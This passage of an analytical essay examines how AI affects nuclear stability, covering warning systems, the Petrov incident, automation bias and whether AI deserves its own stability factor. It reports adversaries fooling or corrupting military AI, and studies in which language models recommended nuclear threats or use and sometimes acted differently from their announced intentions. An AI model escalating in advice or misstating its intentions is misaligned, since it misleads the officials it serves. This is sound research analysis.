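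The effect on stability depends on what the manipulation hides. If China fooled American software into mistaking its mobile launchers for lorries, more of the launchers would survive a first strike, and China would have less reason to fire early. If an attacker fooled a country's warning software into missing incoming missiles, that country could lose weapons it had planned to launch before the missiles arrived. Each side would therefore like the ability to deceive the other's AI but has reason to distrust its own.

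As of September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but thought the use of AI in neighbouring systems "all but certain". An error or manipulation could spread from those systems into nuclear command. Suppose three intelligence reports support the same conclusion, and each has an independent one-in-20 chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is one in 8,000. If all three came from the same corrupted model, that chance would be one in 20, but an officer reading them would still see three sources in agreement.

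Opponents could also deceive people directly, for example with a faked video of a leader making a threat. Shanahan wants the United States to map where AI influences nuclear decisions and to require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Officers would then know which reports to check against sources that did not use generative AI, although disclosure would not reveal whether someone had manipulated a model.

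## Early warning, advice and time to decide

A warning system can be wrong even if nobody has hacked it. A country that launches on a false warning starts a nuclear war by mistake, however high its R in the retaliation formula. AI could make warnings more accurate, but it could also make people quicker to believe them.

### From warning to launch order

Under launch on warning, a country has to detect an attack, decide how to respond and launch its own missiles before the attacking missiles land. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take less than half that.

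Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Officers at a warning centre then check whether the satellites are working properly and whether the launch might be a test or a space rocket. Ground radars provide a separate check, but only once the missiles rise above the horizon, perhaps ten minutes or more after launch. Commanders tell the leader what they think is happening, how confident they are and what the options are. The leader may have less than ten minutes to decide. An order to retaliate still has to reach the crews, who confirm that it is genuine and launch.

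A country that trusts its submarines and mobile launchers to survive can wait until the first warheads land, or fail to.

### Petrov and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. Soviet investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket exhaust.

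By his own account, Petrov reported the warning to his superiors as a malfunction, though Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that he decided not to report it. It is unclear how close the Soviet Union came to launching. As Schwartz and Horowitz say, a report of an attack could have led to immediate retaliation, but other officers would have seen the radar data before the leadership had to decide.

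Petrov relied on his own expectation, which was not in the satellite data, that an American first strike would use many missiles. Engineers could write the same rule into software if they thought of it beforehand. The rule is not completely safe, however, because an attack meant to kill a country's leaders might use only a few missiles.

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, in case a real attack killed the leadership. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

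Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semi-autonomous because the officer in the bunker still had to act, though some accounts describe a machine that could launch missiles by itself. They say it may still be active in some form. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty, but outsiders cannot check what it now does. Its purpose is unclear, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and so it could hardly have deterred anyone. One explanation is that it reassured Soviet leaders that they did not have to act on a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if they died.

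If that is right, Perimeter raised c, the chance that a launch order arrives, and made a hasty launch less likely. It could also have turned a nuclear accident into a war if communications had failed at the same time. Perimeter followed fixed rules and did not need modern AI. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand. Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all other scholars see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use.

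### How likely an alarm is to be real

A very accurate warning system can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Over a million days, it would give about 100 false alarms and detect about one real attack, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

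| Chance of attack on a given day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in 10,000 days | About 1% |
| One in a million | One in a million days | About 50% |
| One in a thousand | One in 10,000 days | About 91% |
| One in a thousand | One in a million days | About 99.9% |

If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, an alarm in peacetime would still be no more than 50% likely to be real. In a crisis where the chance of attack is one in a thousand, even an alarm from the older system is about 91% likely to be real. An officer who dismissed every alarm in such a crisis, as Petrov did, would usually be wrong, even with the same sensors.

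The 91% figure depends on how likely the leader thought an attack was before the alarm. If the true chance in this crisis is one in 100,000, an alarm is only about 9% likely to be real. A leader who wrongly believes the chance is one in 1,000 would still think the alarm 91% likely to be real. Leaders base this belief partly on intelligence reports, so AI that exaggerates an opponent's hostility could make a false alarm more dangerous even if the warning system itself is unchanged.

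False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when opponents move missiles, jam sensors and hold exercises. If the rate rose to one false alarm in 1,000 days, the 91% would fall to 50%.

Adding a second type of sensor can help more than improving the first. Suppose a radar also detects 99.9% of attacks, and wrongly confirms only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. In peacetime, an alarm from both would be about 91% likely to be real, compared with 50% for an alarm from satellites alone if AI had made their false alarms a hundred times rarer. The 91% figure holds only if the two sensors' errors are independent, which they might not be if a single AI model interpreted both sets of data. Waiting for the radar also leaves the leader several fewer minutes to decide.

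### Why the promised error rate may not hold

Nobody can train a warning system on real nuclear attacks between major powers, because there have been none. Developers have plenty of real peacetime data, including missile tests, space launches and past false alarms, but must rely on simulations for a large attack. A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. Simulating a million nights without an attack would not have revealed the fault in the 1983 system unless the simulations included the right combination of sun, cloud and satellite position.

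A very low error rate is also almost impossible to confirm. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur less than once in a million days, operators would need about three million days without a false alarm, or more than 8,000 years. Confirming a rate below once in 10,000 days would still take about 82 years. Developers can run simulated days much faster, but this measures the error rate in the simulation.

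Schwartz and Horowitz add that machine-learning systems are especially opaque, so they could make errors that would be less likely in a rule-based system such as Perimeter. They also note that better data processing is less useful against a country with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process. AI may therefore help most with peacetime tasks for which there are many real examples, such as spotting a failing sensor or recognising a familiar type of space rocket. Relevant data is scarcest for large attacks and for events that only look like them.

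### Time gained and time lost

Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. Suppose, again for illustration, that officers need eight minutes to assess a warning and five to brief the leader, and that sending the order and launching take another seven, for a total of 20 minutes. The table shows how long the leader would have left to decide if AI cut the assessment to three minutes, and if the attacker's missiles took 20 minutes to arrive instead of 30.

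| Time needed for assessment | 30-minute flight | 20-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Eight minutes | 10 minutes to decide | None |
| Three minutes, with AI | 15 minutes to decide | 5 minutes to decide |

In this example, AI gives the leader five extra minutes, but the faster attack takes away ten. Even an instant assessment would not make up the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that advocates of automated retaliation reason this way, arguing that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave people too little time to respond.

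AI can also leave leaders less time to decide by speeding up a conventional war. According to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), decision-support systems can increase the speed and scale at which armed forces find and attack lawful targets. On the first day of the Iran war, American and Israeli forces hit a target about every 86 seconds on average. If a nuclear power came under attack at that rate, its leaders would have little time to work out whether damage to a radar was an accident, part of the conventional campaign or the start of a disarming strike.

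Automated systems on both sides can also react to each other before anyone intervenes. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, though the market recovered. Such reactions are more dangerous with nuclear weapons because a strike cannot be undone.

The value of faster analysis depends on how governments use the time it saves. Five extra minutes are valuable if commanders use them to wait for radar confirmation, but less so if the government decides that launch on warning is now safe enough and that it can put off moving its missiles out of vulnerable silos.

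### When people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on it in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task that required them to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half the students had a computer aid that told them when to act. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

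On six occasions the aid did not report an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). On another six occasions the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong. Students followed this advice an average of 3.92 times (65%). Only one student never followed it, and almost a quarter followed it every time.

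On average, these students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Warning people that a system is fallible may therefore do little to stop them from following it. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for the others. This is a good reason to use such an aid for routine work, but it is less reassuring for nuclear warning, where one rare mistake could outweigh thousands of correct responses.

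Experienced people can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator test in which professional pilots received a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. They later said that the message alone was not enough to justify this. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine incidents in US Army and Navy air defence, a closer parallel to nuclear warning because crews have only minutes or seconds to identify a threat.

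Automation bias could cancel much of the benefit of better software. For example, if an officer without AI recognises 90% of false alarms and the system produces one every 10,000 days, a false alarm reaches the leader about once every 100,000 days. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer but the officer now accepts 65% of them, as the students did, one reaches the leader about every 154,000 days, which is only about 35% less often.

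*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries on how knowledge of AI affects trust in it during a national security task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short training course could make officers trust AI too much, although the participants were members of the public, not trained officers.

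*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a realistic copy of an AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause a lot of collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, they became less averse to it and considered the recommendations more carefully.

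This sample is the most relevant of the three, and it is evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But *Black Box Warfare* also cites reports that during the war in Gaza, operators approved some suggestions from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. People in an experiment know researchers are watching them and do not have thousands of targets to get through.

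Distrusting nuclear warning software is not always safer than trusting it. An officer's distrust may prevent a war if the software reports an attack that is not happening, but it could help to start one if the software correctly identifies an alarm as false.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models now carry out many office tasks and could influence a nuclear decision through the reports and options that a leader's staff prepare. Researchers have therefore begun to test what advice the models give.

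In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country that the model advised and added sentences about the danger, which produced 9,514 questions. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

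No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Anthropic's Claude never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect the countries' real doctrines.

The answers were also inconsistent, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

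Also in August, Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a board game. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent had none. The rules stated that the country's leaders expected to win, that a launch would win immediately and that the opponent could not retaliate. Five of the models launched in most runs, regardless of the language or the state of the game.

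Some of the other models were sensitive to language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the same English question, it launched in 93% of runs when told to write out all its analysis in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. A small change that an office might make for convenience can evidently have a large effect on the advice.

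In the best-known study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), three models played 21 games as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, against each other or copies of themselves. On each turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

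The rules explain part of this, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The simulation also included random accidents, which could only make an action more severe. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents. In both cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme, though already very dangerous, action. Payne also reports this, and acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics.

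All three studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results show how much depends on the setting.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose or reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice in each of many crises | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Last move of a game, no retaliation possible | 93% to 100% of runs |
| Payne | Long game with no stated deadline | 17% of games |
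| Payne | Game with a deadline | Every game |

The units differ, and a game with many turns offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even so, the same model looks like a cautious adviser in one study and a reckless one in another. Any figure for how often "AI" would use nuclear weapons is therefore nearly meaningless without the rules that produced it. The effect of deadlines may be the most worrying result, because a real nuclear crisis would have them. But Payne's deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might have caused part of the change.

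Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models and very little about human leaders. They suggest that the models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies that train the models can check it against the training data.

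The studies are more useful as warnings about AI advice, because they show that a model's recommendation can change with the country, the language or the deadline, or from one attempt to the next. They do not show how a leader would respond to that advice. None of the three gave a model's advice to real officials to see whether it changed their decisions, and Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models'. The models tested are now older versions, and a system that an armed force has set up with its own instructions and documents might behave differently.

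### Threats backed by automatic launch

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but that would not stop a machine from launching. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes such a threat more convincing. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some participants read that Vladimir Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat, and others that an AI system would launch automatically.

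The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. On average, those who read about the automatic system thought Russian nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO attacked, and an accidental launch about 13 points more likely, than the other group did. Of those who read about the system, 20% strongly opposed an attack, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

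In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people but removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more believable, but its effect on support for an attack was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 British members of parliament, each of whom considered both versions. Support for an attack was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, but they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases.

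This combination is odd because, in theory, automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate, or thought backing down from a machine would be easier to justify. With only 117 participants and one scenario, the result could also be partly due to chance.

The scenario removed a major practical difficulty by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to prove this without revealing how the system worked. Even if the other side believed it, the danger would be considerable, because Russian sensors would have to identify a NATO missile or aircraft correctly, and a mistake could start a nuclear war that neither government wanted. The experiments give a government some reason to make such a threat, but they do not suggest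 that it would reliably work, since 42% to 47% of participants in the first experiment still supported attacking.

### AI in nuclear operations in late 2026

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any country allows AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision, although Schwartz and Horowitz do not count Russia among them. The decades-old Perimeter system comes closest to an exception, if it still works as described.

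AI has a larger role in the work surrounding a nuclear decision than in the decision itself. This work includes the processing of satellite data, conventional targeting and plans for missile defence. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. Much less is known about how Russia and China use AI, and all three countries could be keeping a good deal of their use secret.

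AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic dangers, and the evidence on advice supports this. A staff officer could use an ordinary language model to summarise intelligence about an opponent's missile movements, and the summary could reach a leader who does not know that AI helped to write it. The officer's involvement would be enough to satisfy the American promise of 2022 to keep a human in the loop.

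## Should AI be counted as a separate factor?

Negotiators use a list of stability factors to decide what to limit, and military planners use it to decide what to watch. AI should have its own entry only if they could learn something from it that they could not learn from the entries for conventional strike, cyber attack, missile defence and the other factors.

### Four tests for a factor

No government has published rules for adding a factor, but four tests cover most of the list's purposes. A separate factor should affect the incentive to strike first through its own causal path. It should be able to change while the other factors stay the same. Other governments should be able to observe it and to bargain over it.

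Missile defence meets all four criteria. It raises d in the retaliation formula, and a country can build interceptors without changing its own missiles. Chyba (2020) points out in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* that even a minimally credible defence against long-range missiles needs tests that a major rival can see. The ABM Treaty limited such defences for 30 years.

Cyber attack also has a path of its own, because it lowers c and can improve while everything else stays the same. Rivals rarely see a cyber weapon before someone uses it, and no arms control treaty limits one, but 16 of the 20 experts in the 2021 Russian survey still listed cyber attack. Evidently a factor can matter even if governments can neither see it nor bargain over it, although negotiators can do much less with it.

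AI does worse than cyber attack on these tests. It cannot destroy a missile or stop a warhead by itself, so most of its effects on R come through a weapon, sensor or network already on the list. As software, it can change independently, as it did in 2026 when AI models rapidly got better at hacking. But rivals may not notice such a change. Chyba expects governments' own advances in AI to stay hidden until someone uses them, and perhaps afterwards.

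The last column of the table covers one particular use of AI, giving a machine the power to order a nuclear launch.

| Test | Missile defence | Cyber attack | AI in general | Machines that can order a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own causal path | Yes, raises d | Yes, lowers c | Mostly no | Yes, a launch by mistake |
| Can change independently | Yes | Yes | As software, yes, but most effects also need hardware | Yes, by a government's decision |
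| Others can observe it | Largely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Governments can bargain over it | Yes | Hardly, so far | Over some uses | Yes, but without inspections |

### The case against a separate entry

Chyba calls AI an enabling technology, meaning that it affects many areas of military and intelligence work but is not itself a weapon. Arms control negotiators have usually not counted such technologies. Better computers helped make missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, but the START negotiators counted missiles, bombers and warheads, not guidance computers.

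A separate entry could also lead planners to count the same danger twice. Suppose they lower their estimate of s from 50% to 40% because AI helps an opponent find mobile launchers. If they then add AI as a separate threat, they need to explain what effect it has that the lower s doesn't already include.

AI is also too vague a category to measure. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people tend to use the term for whatever computers cannot yet do. Researchers once thought a computer that could beat people at chess would be intelligent, but when one did, they called it programming. Today an entry for AI would cover both software that listens for submarines and software that predicts when a warning radar will need repair. The first threatens an opponent's ability to retaliate and the second makes a mistaken launch less likely, so a single rating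 could not describe both.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the military effects of AI depend more on organisations than on any particular model. If so, it is more useful to watch an armed force's training and procedures than its software.

Cold War history gives this view some support. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, discusses a collection of essays on emerging technologies edited by Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge (2019). In her own essay, Talmadge concludes that new nuclear, targeting and command technologies rarely created pressure to escalate by themselves, and more often accelerated pressures that came from political and military decisions. If AI works the same way, those decisions belong on the list of factors more than AI does.

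### The case for one

Fear of AI can affect stability before anyone deploys the technology. According to Chyba, a government that cannot see a rival's progress is more likely to assume the worst and may then make its own nuclear weapons easier to use.

Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) describe such a fear in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a report from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). In several off-the-record meetings, senior American officials working on defence and export controls could not name a Chinese military AI programme behind their concern about stability. They may have known of secret programmes and declined to discuss them. But if they had none in mind, they were worried about AI in general, and that worry does not fit under conventional strike or cyber attack.

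However, this argument would also justify counting other technologies as separate factors, such as the space weapons that worried the Russian experts before any existed.

Giving machines the power to launch nuclear weapons is a better reason to count AI as a separate factor. Launch on warning covers when a government fires, and cyber attack covers what an enemy does to its command system. A machine that can order a launch could start a war by mistake even if the government would have preferred to wait and no enemy had interfered with its networks.

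Ellison and colleagues consider an automated "dead hand" by far the most destabilising strategic use of AI. They see no clear reason why it would deter an attack better than a declared policy of launch on warning. They also object that it would take away a surviving successor's choice to end the war without retaliating.

Chyba adds an argument from normal accident theory, which holds that serious failures are likely in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too fast for people to intervene. Chyba thinks an American command system run by AI, facing new Russian missiles designed to leave little warning, would probably meet both conditions. Better components might not help much, because the machines on each side could work as designed and their interaction could still start a war.

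These are good reasons to list the delegation of nuclear decisions as a factor, but not to list AI. The Soviet Perimeter system raised the same worry without modern AI. Sorting satellite images with a neural network does use modern AI, but it delegates no decision if people still check the images and decide what to do. An entry for delegation would identify the choice that creates the danger, and it would cover Perimeter but not the image sorter.

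### When one technology changes several terms

AI might also deserve an entry because it can affect several factors at once. Grauer criticises the 2019 essays for mostly studying each technology in isolation, although armed forces will probably use them together. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) gives an example in which cyber attacks and conventional hypersonic missiles could disable an opponent's nuclear forces, and advanced missile defences could then intercept the retaliation. AI could improve all three technologies.

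A hypothetical country has 400 warheads, half of which would survive a first strike. The launch order has a 95% chance of arriving, and the attacker's defences stop 10% of the warheads. The table shows the effect of making each term moderately worse, first separately and then together.

| What changes | s | c | d | Warheads arriving | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 95% | 10% | 171 | |
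| The attacker finds more launchers | 40% | 95% | 10% | 137 | 34 |
| The launch order is less likely to arrive | 50% | 85% | 10% | 153 | 18 |
| Missile defence improves | 50% | 95% | 20% | 152 | 19 |
| All of these | 40% | 85% | 20% | 109 | 62 |

The separate losses add up to 71, but the joint loss is only 62 because an attacker can stop each warhead only once. If a strike destroys a missile on the ground, a blocked launch order or an interceptor cannot stop it again. Adding up the findings of separate studies on strike, cyber attack and missile defence would therefore overstate the total.

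The gap is smaller if the defence stops a fixed number of warheads instead of a fixed share. If the defence had 20 perfect interceptors at first and 40 later, the country would still start with 171 warheads arriving. The separate losses would add up to 75, and the joint loss would be 69.

So the formula gives no reason to think that a combination is worse than the sum of its parts, at least on average. The stronger argument is that AI could make the changes more likely to happen together. Suppose that each of the three has a 10% chance of happening within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that all three happen is 1 in 1,000. If a breakthrough in AI is the only cause of any of them, and always causes all three, the chance is 1 in 10.

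A looser connection is more realistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI breakthrough, and that each change has a 55% chance of happening with the breakthrough and a 5% chance without it. Each change still has a 10% chance overall, but compared with three independent changes, the chance that all three happen rises to about 1 in 60, and the chance that none happens rises from 73% to 78%. A common cause makes both the best and the worst outcomes more likely, and nuclear planners pay most attention to the worst.

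General-purpose models have probably strengthened this connection. Versions of Anthropic's Claude have ranked targets for American forces in Iran and completed a simulated attack on a company network, tasks that would once have required quite different software. But each change in the example also depends on something AI cannot supply, such as enough satellites, a way into an isolated network or a large stock of interceptors, and these are unlikely to become available at the same time. The defender could also use the breakthrough to hide its launchers, repair its networks and design better decoys.

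Analysts can account for a common cause without counting AI as a separate factor. They could keep separate estimates of s, c and d but stop assuming that the three change independently. This would avoid double counting and would also work for other common causes, such as a large increase in an opponent's military budget.

### Whether the 1990 statement already covers AI

The 1990 joint statement's clause on nuclear war through "accident, miscalculation, terrorism, or unexpected technological breakthrough" applies well to AI. A launch caused by faulty warning software would be an accident, an officer who wrongly trusted the software could miscalculate, and a sudden ability to find hidden submarines would be a breakthrough.

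However, the same words would cover almost any new military technology. "Unexpected" also fits AI a little awkwardly, since the major powers have been publishing plans for it for about a decade, though a particular capability could still surprise them.

The two governments used the phrase in a promise about confidence-building, while they named missiles with several warheads as weapons to reduce. They therefore treated a technological breakthrough as a risk to manage through openness and contact, not as a type of weapon to limit. On this reading, the statement already covers the dangers of AI without making AI a stability factor. But only Washington and Moscow agreed to it, so China would have to accept the idea separately.

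### Why insecure countries may take more risks with AI

Horowitz argues that fear of losing the ability to retaliate may lead a government to adopt AI, whereas most arguments about AI and stability treat AI as the cause of a weaker ability to retaliate. A government that fears a disarming attack may accept unreliable automation for the sake of speed or endurance, while one that trusts its second-strike capability has little reason to do so.

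On this theory, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States. It would also explain Russia's interest in nuclear-armed drones. By contrast, the American general in charge of nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly because of its nuclear role.

The earlier example shows why automatic launch might tempt a government. After all three changes, an average of 109 of the country's warheads would arrive, with a 15% chance that no launch order got through. If automatic launch brought c, the chance that an order gets through, back up to 95%, the average would rise to about 122. A confident government would hardly risk an accidental nuclear war for 13 more warheads, but a frightened one might care more that the chance of no retaliation at all had fallen from 15% to 5%.

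Horowitz suggests that the type of government also matters. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to use nuclear weapons. Automation would leave fewer people between the leader and the launch, so an autocrat might accept a higher risk of error in return for more control.

The theory also has a part about trust, which Horowitz divides into three stages:

1. In the automation bias stage, people think a new technology works better than it does. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews relied too much on a system for telling friend from foe, and shot down friendly aircraft. Horowitz considers this stage the most dangerous for strategic stability.
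2. In the trust gap stage, the technology has improved but people do not trust it enough. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. In a nuclear crisis, an officer might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.
3. In the calibration stage, experience has brought people's expectations close to what the technology can really do.

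A small trust gap may be useful, because an officer with some doubts about a good warning system is more likely to catch its rare mistakes. Horowitz also thinks that very slow and very fast progress could both be fairly safe, because armed forces will not deploy the software if progress is slow, and the software may soon become reliable if progress is fast. The most dangerous case is software that is impressive enough to deploy but still unreliable.

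Nuclear forces may never learn how far to trust AI. Officers learn this about ordinary software by seeing it succeed and fail, but they have no real nuclear attacks to learn from. AI developers also release new models every few months, so officers could be using a new version before they have learned the weaknesses of the old one.

Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test such claims. Russia is a difficult case because its second-strike capability looks safe for now, yet it has pursued the Poseidon nuclear drone. Horowitz could reply that a government acts on its own confidence in that capability, which outsiders may misjudge. But analysts would be reasoning in a circle if they inferred Russia's lack of confidence from Poseidon and then used it to explain why Russia pursued the drone.

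If the theory is right, AI is less independent of the other factors than it looks, because part of its danger comes from weak survivability. The theory also suggests a vicious circle in which one country uses AI to find its rival's launchers, the rival automates its launch procedures, and both then face a higher risk of accidental war. Quieter submarines or better-protected command posts could break the circle without any agreement on AI.

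### How studies and surveys classify AI

Researchers disagree about where AI belongs partly because they sort technologies in different ways. Chyba uses three groups of questions about how fast a technology advances and spreads, what it does to deterrence and defence, and how it affects decisions in a crisis. The answers for AI depend on how it is used, so Chyba examines one specific use, tracking mobile missiles with large numbers of satellites.

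According to Grauer, Sechser, Narang and Talmadge distinguish between incentives to engage in an arms race in peacetime, to strike first in a crisis and to escalate during a war. Under this scheme, a technology could be harmless in peacetime but dangerous in a crisis. But Grauer notes that the contributors define strategic stability differently, which makes it hard to combine their findings. Escalation in a conventional war would count as instability under the narrow definition only if it increased the incentive for a nuclear first strike.

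HCSS's *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (2022) follows each technology from production through proliferation and deployment to use, which helps to show where governments could intervene. In the centre's 2025 report, Ellison and colleagues compare AI, space systems, cyber weapons, hypersonic weapons and directed-energy weapons (such as lasers) by military task. They surveyed 25 experts from several continents, who scored the impact of each technology from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of experts who chose 4 or 5.

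| Task | AI | Highest-rated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming first strike | 24% | Hypersonic weapons, 68% |
| Surprise attack aimed at quick defeat | 19% | Hypersonic weapons, 56% |
| Disrupting an enemy's targeting and analysis | 66% | Space systems, 81% |
| Deception | 52% | AI and cyber weapons, 52% each |
| Disrupting communications | 42% | Space systems, 85% |
| Delegating launch authority | 42% | AI, 42% |
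| Concealing forces | 28% | Space systems, 42% |
| Protecting forces | 19% | Space systems, 47% |

Delegation is the only task for which AI ranked first on its own. For a disarming strike, it scored far below hypersonic weapons and space systems, and Ellison and colleagues comment that AI mainly improves existing functions. Both results support counting delegation, rather than AI, as a separate factor.

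The sample is small. The percentages for hypersonic weapons fit 25 answers, but those for the other four technologies fit 21, so fewer experts probably scored those four. If 21 did, the 42% for delegation represents nine people, compared with four each for space systems and cyber weapons. The experts may also have had different uses of AI in mind when they scored it.

Larger surveys are less specific about AI. In *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) asked 30 experts to forecast the development of 12 technologies in the United States, Russia and China until 2040, and to score the technologies' effects on arms race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles. On average, the experts expected a negative impact, according to *New Research Report*, a summary from IFSH, their institute in Hamburg. In *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, Onderco and Zutt surveyed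 85 experts, interviewed 14 decision-makers and concluded that emerging technologies increase nuclear risk but can also bring some benefits.

How researchers ask the question probably affects the answer a lot. Ellison and colleagues gave their experts a list that already included AI, so every expert who completed it had to rate AI. The Russian experts wrote their own lists in 2021, and few if any named AI separately. Interest in AI also grew a lot between the two surveys, so the wording cannot explain the whole difference. A new survey with an open question would be the simplest way to find out whether specialists now name AI as a factor unprompted.

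### AI projects as targets

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a different connection between AI and deterrence in which AI projects themselves become the targets. Rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise the proposal in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

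A government that believed a rival's AI would soon be able to disarm it would have a reason to act while its R was still high. This would be a separate causal path, since no existing weapon would have changed. The proposal relies on sabotage, not on a nuclear first strike, but a nuclear power whose data centres were attacked might fear that its command networks were next.

One important weakness in the comparison with mutual assured destruction is timing. A country whose nuclear forces would survive an attack can wait to retaliate, but sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds, which encourages countries to act early on uncertain intelligence. It is also much harder to tell how close an AI project is to success than whether a nuclear weapon has exploded.

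### What governments could agree on

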